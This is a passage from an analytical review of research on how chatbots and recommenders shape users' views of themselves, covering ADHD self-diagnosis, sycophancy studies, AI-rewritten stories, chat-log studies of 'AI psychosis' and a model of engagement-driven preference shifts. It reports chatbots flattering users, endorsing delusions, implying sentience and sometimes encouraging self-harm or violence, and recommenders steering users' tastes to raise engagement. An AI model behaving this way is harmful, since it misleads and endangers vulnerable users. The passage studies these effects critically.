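The experiment also differed from a real conversation in that each step went into a new chat containing all the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's replies. The assistant therefore couldn't build on its own earlier mistakes, which could make things worse in ordinary use. If Dana's assistant has already told her that her history fits ADHD, that sentence is still in the text it works from when she asks again. And because the users were invented, the experiment shows what assistants reply but not whether anyone believes them. The Toronto workshop, where half an hour of teaching raised students' belief that they had ADHD, suggests that some people would.

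### Giving symptoms a gender

An assistant's answers may also depend on who the user is. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of ADHD symptoms based on Reddit posts and made it assign each one to "women", "men" or "basketball". The last option was meant to catch meaningless answers, and GPT-4o avoided it in about 90% of responses. Among those responses, it assigned 80.4% of the descriptions of inattention to women, and 93.1% of those that combined inattention with hyperactivity.

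The pattern changed when the researchers replaced the words "women" and "men" with first names such as Kristin and Shawn. GPT-4o then gave only 38.5% of the inattention sentences to a woman's name, and 60.7% of the combined ones. Women made up about 60% of the patients in each of these groups at the Dutch clinics used as a benchmark. Older studies, however, usually found more men than women with ADHD. The researchers suggest that naming a gender outright may trigger the model's training against bias and make it overcorrect.

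The order of the options could explain part of this. "Women" always came before "men", but the man's name always came before the woman's, so a model that tended to pick the first option would produce the reversal for inattention. That tendency would not explain why women's names still got most of the combined sentences.

The task also ran in the opposite direction to Dana's question, because GPT-4o had to choose a gender for a symptom, whereas Dana wants to know whether someone with her symptoms has ADHD. A model could link inattention strongly with women and still give men and women the same advice. Researchers could test for differences in advice more directly by sending an assistant the same life story twice, once from a woman and once from a man. A difference in either direction would matter, because doctors have often overlooked ADHD in women, and an assistant could mislead women by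 repeating that mistake or by suggesting ADHD too readily.

### Becoming more like the assistant

People may change how they see themselves without anyone labelling them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 American adults rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. Half chose from personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and half from impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the answers.

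They measured how far each participant was from GPT-4o by adding up the gaps between their ratings. Suppose there were only three traits. GPT-4o rates itself 80 for cheerful, 70 for organised and 10 for jealous, while Dana rates herself 60, 75 and 30. The distance between them is

|60 − 80| + |75 − 70| + |30 − 10| = 20 + 5 + 20 = 45

After the chat, Dana gives herself 65, 80 and 25. The gaps are now 15, 10 and 15, so the distance has fallen to 40. By this measure, she has moved 5 points towards the assistant.

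In the real experiment, the distance over all 20 traits fell by an average of 25 points, or about 1.3 points per trait. It fell from 419 to 383 among people who had discussed personal topics and from 455 to 438 among the rest. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .026), and people who chatted for longer tended to move further. These shifts are small, given that participants' ratings changed by nearly 8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, mostly in ways that brought them no closer to GPT-4o.

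Few participants had discussed the traits directly, and fewer than 1% of the exchanges mentioned one, so the chatbot can't have caused the shift in how participants saw themselves mainly by telling them what they were like. Among those who discussed personal topics, 72% said they had noticed no such change.

Li and colleagues conclude that users' self-concepts move towards the assistant's personality. But the invented example could also be explained by Dana coming to think better of herself. She rated herself 5 points more favourably on every trait, which moved her further from the assistant on organisation. Her overall distance from it still fell, because GPT-4o rates itself as cheerful, sincere and hardly ever jealous, so users whose self-image improves will usually end up closer to it.

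The published averages allow a rough check of whether participants' self-ratings moved towards GPT-4o's ratings or just became more favourable. Both explanations predict higher self-ratings on the six positive traits where participants started clearly below GPT-4o, and lower self-ratings on the eight negative traits, where they started above it. All fourteen averages changed that way. The explanations predict different changes on the four positive traits where participants started clearly above GPT-4o. Ratings for "generous" and "organized" rose slightly, away from the model's, while ratings for "affectionate" and "loyal" fell slightly, towards them. None of the four moved by more than 2 points. A general lift in self-regard therefore explains the results about as well as a pull towards GPT-4o does. The researchers could run a sharper test on their existing data by looking, for each person,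 only at the traits on which she had rated herself more favourably than the model had.

They argue that the group with impersonal topics rules out the possibility that people's answers simply become more stable when they fill in a questionnaire twice. The comparison helps with that, but it doesn't rule out a rise in self-regard. The personal topics included an accomplishment that made the participant proud and a most treasured memory, and thinking about those for nine minutes might improve anyone's opinion of themselves.

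A group that filled in both questionnaires without chatting would show how much the ratings drift on their own. A group that wrote alone about the same proud moments would show whether the chatbot added anything. To find out whether the chatbot's personality matters, researchers would have to vary it. If people who talked to a grumpy, disorganised assistant came to see themselves as a little grumpier and more disorganised, a better mood could not explain the change.

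The idea is plausible because the same thing seems to happen between people. Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Welker and colleagues in which the self-views of two people converged as they talked. But friends pull one another in different directions, whereas millions of people talk to the same model. In the group with personal topics, the average distance between two participants fell by about 5%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that shared assistants could make people's self-concepts more alike. Their test treated 1,035 pairs as independent, although the pairs came from only 46 people, so it exaggerates how certain the result is. A general rise in self-regard would also make people's ratings more alike by moving them towards the same end of the scale. The researchers did not measure whether the changes lasted until the next day.

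### Taking the user's side

Agreement by itself can raise people's opinion of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had people discuss politics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Short chats with an agreeable chatbot made people more certain and more extreme in their opinions. They also became more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the chats were about politics. This makes the simpler reading of Li and colleagues' result more credible. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased, so they were unlikely to discount the flattery.

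People often tell assistants about their quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) compared how eleven models and human respondents judged things that users said they had done. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including in some cases that involved deception. They also frequently sided with people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong.

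The researchers then ran experiments, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. People who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, than people who got a non-sycophantic version. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that assistant again. Training on users' approval is one source of sycophancy, so these preferences would tend to preserve it.

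This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. It mostly concerns how people understood a single event, and one quarrel doesn't necessarily change how people see themselves. But people judge what they are like partly by how they think they have behaved. If Dana tells an assistant about each argument with her sister and hears each time that she was reasonable, she may come to see herself as a patient person with a difficult sister. A loyal friend might tell her the same thing, and the experiments did not compare assistants with friends, but a friend sometimes knows the sister and doesn't have to rely only on Dana's account.

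### Rewriting a bad week

An assistant can also change someone's account of events by disagreeing with it. In cognitive reframing, a standard therapy technique, clients learn to question a harsh thought such as "I'm a failure" and find a fairer one. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when software does this for them. Twenty-eight people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then looked for distorted thinking in the text, challenged it, and rewrote the whole story in the first person. Participants saw only the finished rewrite.

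Readers generally felt better after reading the text. Their negative feelings fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale and the intensity of their emotions by 1.39 points on a ten-point scale, while their positive feelings barely changed. They rated the text as closer to the person they wanted to be (up 0.61 on a five-point scale) but further from who they felt they were now (down 1.29). Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points, as would be expected given that they hadn't written it.

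Some participants welcomed the new version. One said it felt as though she was writing it herself and giving herself guidance, and another was glad to see his failed attempt to help a neighbour as part of a shared effort. Others found it too far from their real feelings. A student whose visa kept him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected, and called it "empty talk". Another complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts" of her story. A third said that so much positivity made his dark side "seem even darker".

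Some participants treated the software as a mirror, some as another self and some as an outsider giving advice. Those who saw a mirror found the suggestions easier to take in, because the words "I" and "my" made the suggestions sound like their own thoughts. That could speed up a useful change of mind, but it could also lead someone to accept a mistaken description they would have questioned from a stranger. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, likewise places people's relationships with AI on a scale from separate to merged.

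Yang and colleagues had no control group, so some of the relief may have come from writing about the problem or from a few minutes passing. None of the participants reported a current mental health diagnosis. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anyone still held the new view of events a week later. A follow-up could ask people to retell the story from memory after a month and see whether they told their own version or the software's.

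Reframing and sycophancy are easy to confuse because both can make people feel better. A therapist who reframes "I'm a failure" has to check it against what happened, and may conclude that the client did let someone down and should apologise. GPT-4o had only one page from each participant to check against. Its rewrites were often kinder than the originals, but the study did not measure whether they were more accurate.

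### "Highly sensitive"

Some users ask outright for a label. The Chinese-language feature *我想听什么，AI就说什么，那为什么不可以呢？* (roughly, "AI says whatever I want to hear, so why not?"; 凤凰网, 2026) reports on a journalist's interviews with dozens of people who confided in chatbots. Nearly all of them had asked a chatbot what kind of person they were. The answers were strikingly similar. "Highly sensitive" came up most often, and other labels included "anxious attachment" and "high-functioning trauma survivor".

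This is journalism, with no count of the replies and no transcripts to check, so the similarity may not be real. If it is, people who spend their evenings discussing their feelings with a chatbot may be more sensitive than most, or the label may fit almost anyone. Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's readiness to accept vague, mildly flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, as readers of horoscopes do. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking users how well descriptions written for someone else fit them.

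Some of the labels were unflattering. Xu Lai set up a counsellor in Gemini in 2025, the year before she finished her doctorate, and told it to keep flattery to a minimum. It told her that she had a "judge" inside her, and later added "impostor syndrome" and "masochistic self-confirmation". She found these labels uncomfortable but useful, because a vague feeling was easier to deal with once it had a name. Many people report similar relief after a psychiatric diagnosis, but in both cases the relief is weak evidence that the label is correct.

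Another woman, Xiaoshui, could not stop scrolling on her phone after eleven at night and wondered whether she lacked self-control or had ADHD. ChatGPT instead suggested "compensatory freedom", because she was overworked and late evening was the only time she had to herself. So assistants don't always push people towards a diagnosis. ChatGPT's explanation might be just as wrong, though, and nobody seems to have tested it by reducing her working hours.

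Assistants also label people who aren't in the conversation. A third user, Wanzi, asked ChatGPT about a failing relationship, and it suggested that her partner might be autistic. She came to feel that ChatGPT portrayed other people as bad and made the world seem dangerous. A counsellor told 凤凰网 that she avoids labelling clients and tries to find out why they want a label. But the product manager of an AI counselling app said users complained most often that it asked too many questions when they wanted a definite answer. A company that acts on such feedback will end up with an app that labels people more.

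*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some felt understood by ChatGPT after clinicians had dismissed them. One had it write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic manual, filled it in, and felt sure "without a shadow of a doubt" of being autistic. Others warned against using ChatGPT this way, and one pointed out that "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you".

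The posts can't show how often ChatGPT was right, because the researchers had no independent diagnoses. They show that some users know about sycophancy and discount what the assistant tells them. They also describe an effect on identity unrelated to diagnosis. Some people had ChatGPT rewrite their messages to sound less blunt, and one came to depend on it for every email and felt that an algorithm was dealing with people on the user's behalf. That user called it "the ultimate masking", a reference to hiding autistic traits to fit in.

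### Whether an assistant can take part in a loop

Another of those users got ChatGPT to describe itself as autistic, or at least "autism-adjacent". A person who accepted that description might join a group, ask for different treatment at work or argue about what the word means, but it presumably didn't change how ChatGPT responded to its next user.

Fellows (2023) builds on this difference in *Making Up a Mimic*. She argues that AI tools belong to an indifferent kind, like quarks, but she calls them "mimics" because their designers have made them look like members of an interactive kind. They can label people as a therapist does, but they neither know nor care about the labels they give or receive.

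Fellows expects this to slow human looping. One of Hacking's examples was homosexuality, which began as a medical category until gay people took it over and changed it through protest. They could win arguments against their opponents, but someone whom a chatbot misdescribes has nobody to argue with, and the chatbot's training text may preserve old descriptions that campaigners have already changed elsewhere. Fellows cites Bender and colleagues, who worried that models trained on vast amounts of older text would lose the new ways of describing police shootings that the Black Lives Matter movement had introduced.

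Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that large language models take part in these loops directly, because they both classify people and are classified. The argument doesn't require the models to be conscious. Beyer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having beliefs and aims when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, also expect machines to join people in applying and extending the categories people use to make sense of the world.

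Fellows is probably right that a chatbot doesn't care about its label, but that alone doesn't exclude it from a loop, in which a description changes the thing it describes. Infants with autism don't know their label either, and Hacking included them because the adults around them act on it. Developers can likewise act on a model's label, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Beyer's conclusion requires little more than this, and it is fairly modest, since sheepdogs and bacteria can take part in loops in the same way.

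It matters more whether assistants slow down changes in human categories, as Fellows predicts. Some evidence suggests they can. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan cite research in which GPT-4 models gave diagnoses that the current edition of the American diagnostic manual has dropped, such as paranoid schizophrenia. But companies now replace their models often, and many assistants can search the web, so they need not lag as far behind as they did when Fellows was writing. Assistants might even speed changes up, because they can apply labels that no committee has approved. Chatbots have told people, for example, that they are "high-functioning trauma survivors".

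Users can argue with an assistant, so her point about having nobody to argue with needs some adjusting too. The ADHD experiment suggests that they often persuade it too easily, but this usually affects only their own chat or the notes it keeps about them. A psychiatrist who hears the same objection from twenty patients may start to doubt her idea of the disorder. An assistant can change its answer for a million users and still describe the next one as it described the first, unless its developers train it on those objections.

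## Delusions formed with chatbots and the label "AI psychosis"

In the experiments on assistants, people's views of themselves mostly shifted by a few points on a scale. Some users report far larger changes. After weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, they believed that they had woken a conscious machine, founded a new branch of mathematics, or uncovered something that powerful people wanted to suppress. Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion when evidence against it doesn't shift it. Many of these delusions are partly about the self, since people who believe they have a mission to save the world, or enemies who watch their every move, also believe they are important.

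The press popularised the name "AI psychosis" for such cases, while researchers often call them "delusional spirals". Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but these are much rarer than delusions in the reported cases.

### How a belief could grow in conversation

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's statements. They compare this to *folie à deux*, in which two people reinforce a delusion they share.

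Suppose a user named Martin has slept badly for a week and keeps seeing the same number on receipts and number plates. He asks an assistant whether the number could be a message for him. Training on people's approval has made the assistant agreeable, so it replies that he may be noticing a pattern that others miss, and suggests three things the number might mean. Martin picks the one that suits him and comes back more convinced. The conversation now contains both his belief and the assistant's endorsement, so the next reply is more likely to build on them. When his wife objects, he types in her objections and the assistant explains them away. He starts talking less to her, the person most likely to change his mind.

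Martin need not be a bad reasoner to be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a flattering chatbot could draw even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. As a simpler illustration, suppose Martin starts with a 1% chance that his idea is true, and thinks the assistant endorses true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds by four, so five of them turn odds of 1 to 99 into 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if the assistant endorses nearly everything, those five replies are almost no evidence that the idea is true. He also counted them as five separate opinions, although the earlier replies were part of the model's input when it produced each later one.

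Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who already have mental health problems. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people have fewer chances to check an idea with someone else, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them.

To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 short conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. This is some evidence about chatbots, although the researchers had told some copies to reinforce paranoia. It is hardly evidence about people, because the worker was also a language model. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

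### The chat logs of nineteen users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected real users' chatbot logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them, and journalists referred some participants. The final sample had 19 users and 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user accounted for nearly a third of the messages, and the longest conversation had 5,067. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages whose model the researchers could identify.

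The team read logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Gemini model applied the codes to every message, and human raters checked a sample of 560. The table gives the average rate across users for some of the chatbot codes. The last column shows how many of the model's flags in that sample most raters agreed with.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Flags the raters upheld |
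|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought in themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented what the chatbot could do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
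| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The samples for each code are tiny, but they suggest that some of these rates are much too high. If raters would reject two thirds of the flags for grand significance, the true rate may be closer to 12% than to 37.5%. The rates for endorsing delusions and implying sentience seem more reliable. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate. Because chatbots' replies are usually longer and have more room for a delusional sentence, this difference doesn't show that the delusions started with the chatbots.

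Some of the logs fit Martin's story closely. One user came to believe in a way of seeing into the future after a chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another showed a chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the user's beliefs about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something others had worked to suppress. But the model flagged only 2.7% of chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence. The logs are also weak evidence on whether users lost outside correction, because they don't record how much users talked with friends.

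The researchers read every user message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The percentages are less certain than the events, because raters upheld only three of ten flags for facilitating self-harm and three of ten for facilitating violence.

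After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to receive it.

### Whether the chatbot or the user drives the spiral

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to ask who was influencing whom. In their model, a delusional message raises the log-odds that a later message will be delusional by

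β × e^(−λn)

where n is the number of turns since, β is the initial strength and λ is the rate at which the influence fades. The researchers estimated both numbers for each direction of influence.

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots (β = 5.68, λ = 1.51), while chatbots had a weaker effect on users that faded more slowly (β = 1.25, λ = 0.86). The chatbot's effect overtakes the user's after a little over two turns, but by then each adds less than 0.2 to the log-odds, so a single message has little lasting effect on the other party. Most of the persistence came from the chatbots' own earlier messages, whose influence took about two and a half turns to halve and accumulated over successive delusional replies. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start a delusional exchange and that chatbots keep it going.

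A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. This supports a loop, but it shows only that chatbots' messages help predict users' messages, not that they cause them. In a conversation about faster-than-light travel, both sides will write delusional messages for as long as the topic lasts. A user who is falling ill for some other reason will also write more of them each week, whatever the chatbot replies. Radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. An experiment could show whether chatbots cause delusions, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

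Researchers can experiment on the chatbots, though. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users to other models and scored the new replies. The rate of delusional behaviours was 86.2% for the original replies, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. These figures overstate the improvement because the researchers had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o itself again on the same text, it scored only 50.3%, which is still far worse than GPT-5.4.

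Longer conversations also raised the rate of delusional behaviours in GPT-5.4's replies, by about 4 percentage points for every 100 additional earlier messages, even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown them. This is good evidence for the step in which the conversation itself shapes the next reply, but it doesn't show how much that reply changes the person reading it.

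### What reports of harm leave out

A larger set of cases comes from a form on the Human Line Project's website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from people close to users. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Many reports described isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four described a death by suicide.

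None of this evidence can show how common such episodes are. People had to hear of the group, connect their trouble with a chatbot and choose to report it, and nobody counted the heavy users who came to no harm. The 185 reports could fit a rate of one user in a thousand or one in a million. The sources also don't independently confirm one another, because the almost 300 cases that *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* mentions come from the Human Line Project, as do some of the 19 sets of logs.

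The reports are also weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm. More than half of the people who wrote about themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis, and some might have become ill without a chatbot. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and ChatGPT began to draw on past chats. The timing is consistent with those features causing harm, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, and the reporting form opened in August 2025, when people remembered recent episodes best.

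Reports like these are still useful for detecting a danger. Drug regulators collect unverified accounts of side effects for the same reason, then look for better evidence when a pattern appears. Morrin and colleagues similarly describe their findings as an early signal.

### The argument over a new diagnosis

"AI psychosis" is not an official diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against making it one, without taking a side. The case in favour rests on three premises: that these episodes differ from known disorders, that chatbots help cause them, and that a separate diagnosis would do more good than harm.

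The claim that these episodes differ from familiar forms of psychosis has some support. People have had delusions about technology for a century, but a radio could not answer back and add details to the delusion. Some patients with psychosis feel that an outside force controls them against their will, whereas these users gladly hand decisions to the chatbot. They also withdraw from people while remaining intensely sociable with the chatbot. But psychiatrists already have diagnoses that might fit, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, or a relapse of an existing illness. They can record chatbot use as a contributing stress, as they would a bereavement. The apparent pattern also comes largely from press stories and case reports, where dramatic examples are more likely to appear.

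The weakest premise behind the label "AI psychosis" is that chatbots cause the psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established. They suggest asking patients how they respond to periods without the chatbot. Recovery after stopping would be some evidence that the chatbot contributed, but people often stop when they enter hospital, start medication and begin to sleep again, and these changes could also explain the recovery.

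The label's practical benefits are clearer. A doctor who knows the term may ask a newly psychotic patient about chatbots, and might otherwise miss something that is sustaining the delusion. Treatment could then include using the chatbot less and reviewing its claims with a therapist. Researchers with an agreed definition could count cases and compare studies. Doctors and insurers might take patients more seriously, and chatbot companies would face more pressure to fix their products.

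The label "AI psychosis" could add to the stigma of psychosis. It could also draw attention away from other possible harms, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder or agreeing with someone with an eating disorder about her weight.

Most of the benefits require a shared name and a working definition, but not recognition of a new disorder. Doctors can already ask about chatbots, and Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that they do so whether or not the diagnosis is adopted. A middle course would be to list "AI psychosis" as a condition for further study, as the American diagnostic manual did with internet gaming disorder. That listing gave researchers something to investigate before anyone had settled whether it was a disorder. This approach seems to fit the present evidence better than full recognition.

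### How the label could change the cases

Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that the label could have looping effects. People may interpret their experiences using a label they first saw online or in a conversation with a chatbot.

Reading about "AI psychosis" could help some users. A user who reads about a man who trusted a chatbot's praise and lost his job may recognise himself early enough to close the app and talk to his wife. But another user might spend three excited weeks on a bad theory, drop it when a friend points out the mistake, and later decide that she had been psychotic. She may then trust her own judgement less than she should. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people may already be applying the label to mania without psychosis and to emotional dependence on a chatbot, and that it could become slang for ordinary heavy use. If researchers count such cases, concept creep could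 widen the definition.

The way evidence is collected could also reinforce the loop. The Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends offered "psychosis" and "delusions" as boxes to tick, and asked whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the reports with delusions. Criteria based on these reports would partly reflect what the form asked about, much as therapists who asked for more alters helped shape the picture of multiple personality. The belief may well be the most common theme in reality too, since it was also prominent in the chat logs.

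The category may also shift as chatbots change. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from conversations with GPT-4o and other models of its time. If developers train later models not to claim sentience or praise every theory, new cases may look quite different, and a definition based on 2025 cases could miss them.

Looping is so far only a prediction about "AI psychosis". Researchers could test it by using dated chat logs to compare episodes from before the label became widely known in 2025 with later ones on the same model. If later users began to describe themselves in the label's terms, and their episodes more closely resembled the published cases, the label would be a likely reason. The loop would be complete only if psychiatrists then revised their description of the condition to fit those users.

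## Systems that gain from changing what users want

Much of the influence described so far is a by-product of giving people what they already respond to. But a system can also score better because its users have changed. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever engineers train a system to raise engagement over weeks or months and some tastes produce more engagement than others.

Suppose a recommender can show Dana either a mix of videos or only videos about ADHD each evening. If it shows her the mix, she watches for 30 minutes a night and her tastes don't change. The ADHD videos interest her less at first, so she watches them for only 20 minutes a night. But after three evenings she wants them more, and from then on she watches for 50 minutes a night.

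| Evenings counted | Total minutes, mixture | Total minutes, ADHD videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 |
| 10 | 300 | 410 |

A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to show. A short-sighted policy, which maximises tonight's viewing, picks the mixture every night. A far-sighted policy, which maximises total viewing over at least five evenings, picks the ADHD videos because the later gain in viewing exceeds the 30 minutes lost at the start.

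Engineers often control how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The system then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is tonight's viewing time, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. If γ is 0, only tonight counts. In Dana's case, the ADHD videos win once γ is above about 0.69.

Engineers usually pursue such long-run goals with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different choices and training makes the ones that lead to more reward more likely. If ADHD videos this week lead to longer viewing next week, training will favour them, even if the system has no concept of what Dana wants. The sum also doesn't measure whether the change is good for her. If she could learn to love opera and would then watch it for 50 minutes a night, the same training would favour opera, and she might be grateful.

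Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for those tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with lukewarm ones. In an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, which Sparr (2022) describes in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a simple reinforcement learning recommender learned to polarise its users to get more clicks. This result depended on the assumption that people can become more extreme when they see opposing political views, as an experiment on social media had suggested.

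### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to predict these shifts before they deploy a new recommender. Their model uses five main symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| uₜ | The user's preferences at step t, written as a vector |
| xₜ | The item the user chooses at step t, a vector in the same space |
| sₜ | The slate, or the selection of items on offer at step t |
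| zₜ | The user's whole internal state, which includes uₜ and anything else that affects later behaviour |
| π | The policy, which turns the history of slates and choices into the next slate |

Engagement is the product of the preferences and the chosen item:

r̂ₜ = uₜ · xₜ

In the simulation, preferences and items are arrows of length 1 on a circle, so this product is the cosine of the angle between them. An item pointing the same way as the user's preferences scores 1, one at right angles scores 0, and one pointing the opposite way scores −1.

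At each step the policy offers a slate, the user picks an item, and the user's internal state changes from zₜ to zₜ₊₁ in a way that depends on the slate. The model assumes that the probability of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β uₜ·x)

Here β measures how consistently users pick what they like. At β = 0 they choose at random from the slate, and at high β they nearly always take the best match.

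The researchers then trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network takes in past slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The choice formula converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual picks, without ever giving it the preferences themselves.

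To forecast how a new policy would change people's preferences, the researchers average many simulated runs. At each step of a run, the policy chooses a slate, and the researchers draw a simulated choice from the network and add both to the history.

A forecast doesn't say whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few that they consider "safe", then penalise departures from them. The distance between the shifts a policy causes and the safe ones is

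D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

where E is an average over possible runs and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for the preferences the user would have had at step t if they had changed only in the safe way. D is large when users enjoy what they choose but would not have enjoyed it otherwise.

They use two safe cases. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences, u₀. In the other, her preferences drift as they would if she had received a random feed, which gives uₜʳⁿᵈ. The researchers call this drift "natural preference shifts". Subtracting both penalties from engagement and rescaling gives the objective

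Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(uₜʳⁿᵈ · xₜ)]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe cases count. Both were 1 in the experiments, so the best items were those that a user likes now and would also have liked at the start and after a random feed.

The simulated users began with preferences around 130° on the circle. With a random feed, they mostly drifted towards 80°. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users chose much more consistently near 270°, which made them easier to please there. The far-sighted policy without a penalty drove users towards that region, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way less strongly. The table gives total engagement when the researchers fully knew how users' preferences changed.

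| Policy | Judged by the preferences it induced | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted policy without a penalty got the most engagement. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose were on balance neither good nor bad, with a score of −0.08. Adding the penalty raised that score to 6.21 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would accept it willingly.

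The penalised far-sighted policy also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). Some of its apparent safety may come from continuing to give people what they used to want, as happened with the Instagram page that was still full of Disney years after its owner lost interest.

As expected, this policy scored best on the sum of the three measures, which it was trained to maximise. A more informative test used the neural network in place of full knowledge, because a real company would have to rely on something similar. Policies trained on the network's simulated users showed much the same pattern. Without a penalty, the far-sighted policy scored 6.40 by induced preferences and −1.24 by initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.48 and 5.61. The network overestimated the original unpenalised policy's score by initial preferences, giving 1.28 instead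 of −0.08, but still ranked that policy below the penalised one.

### What the model takes for granted

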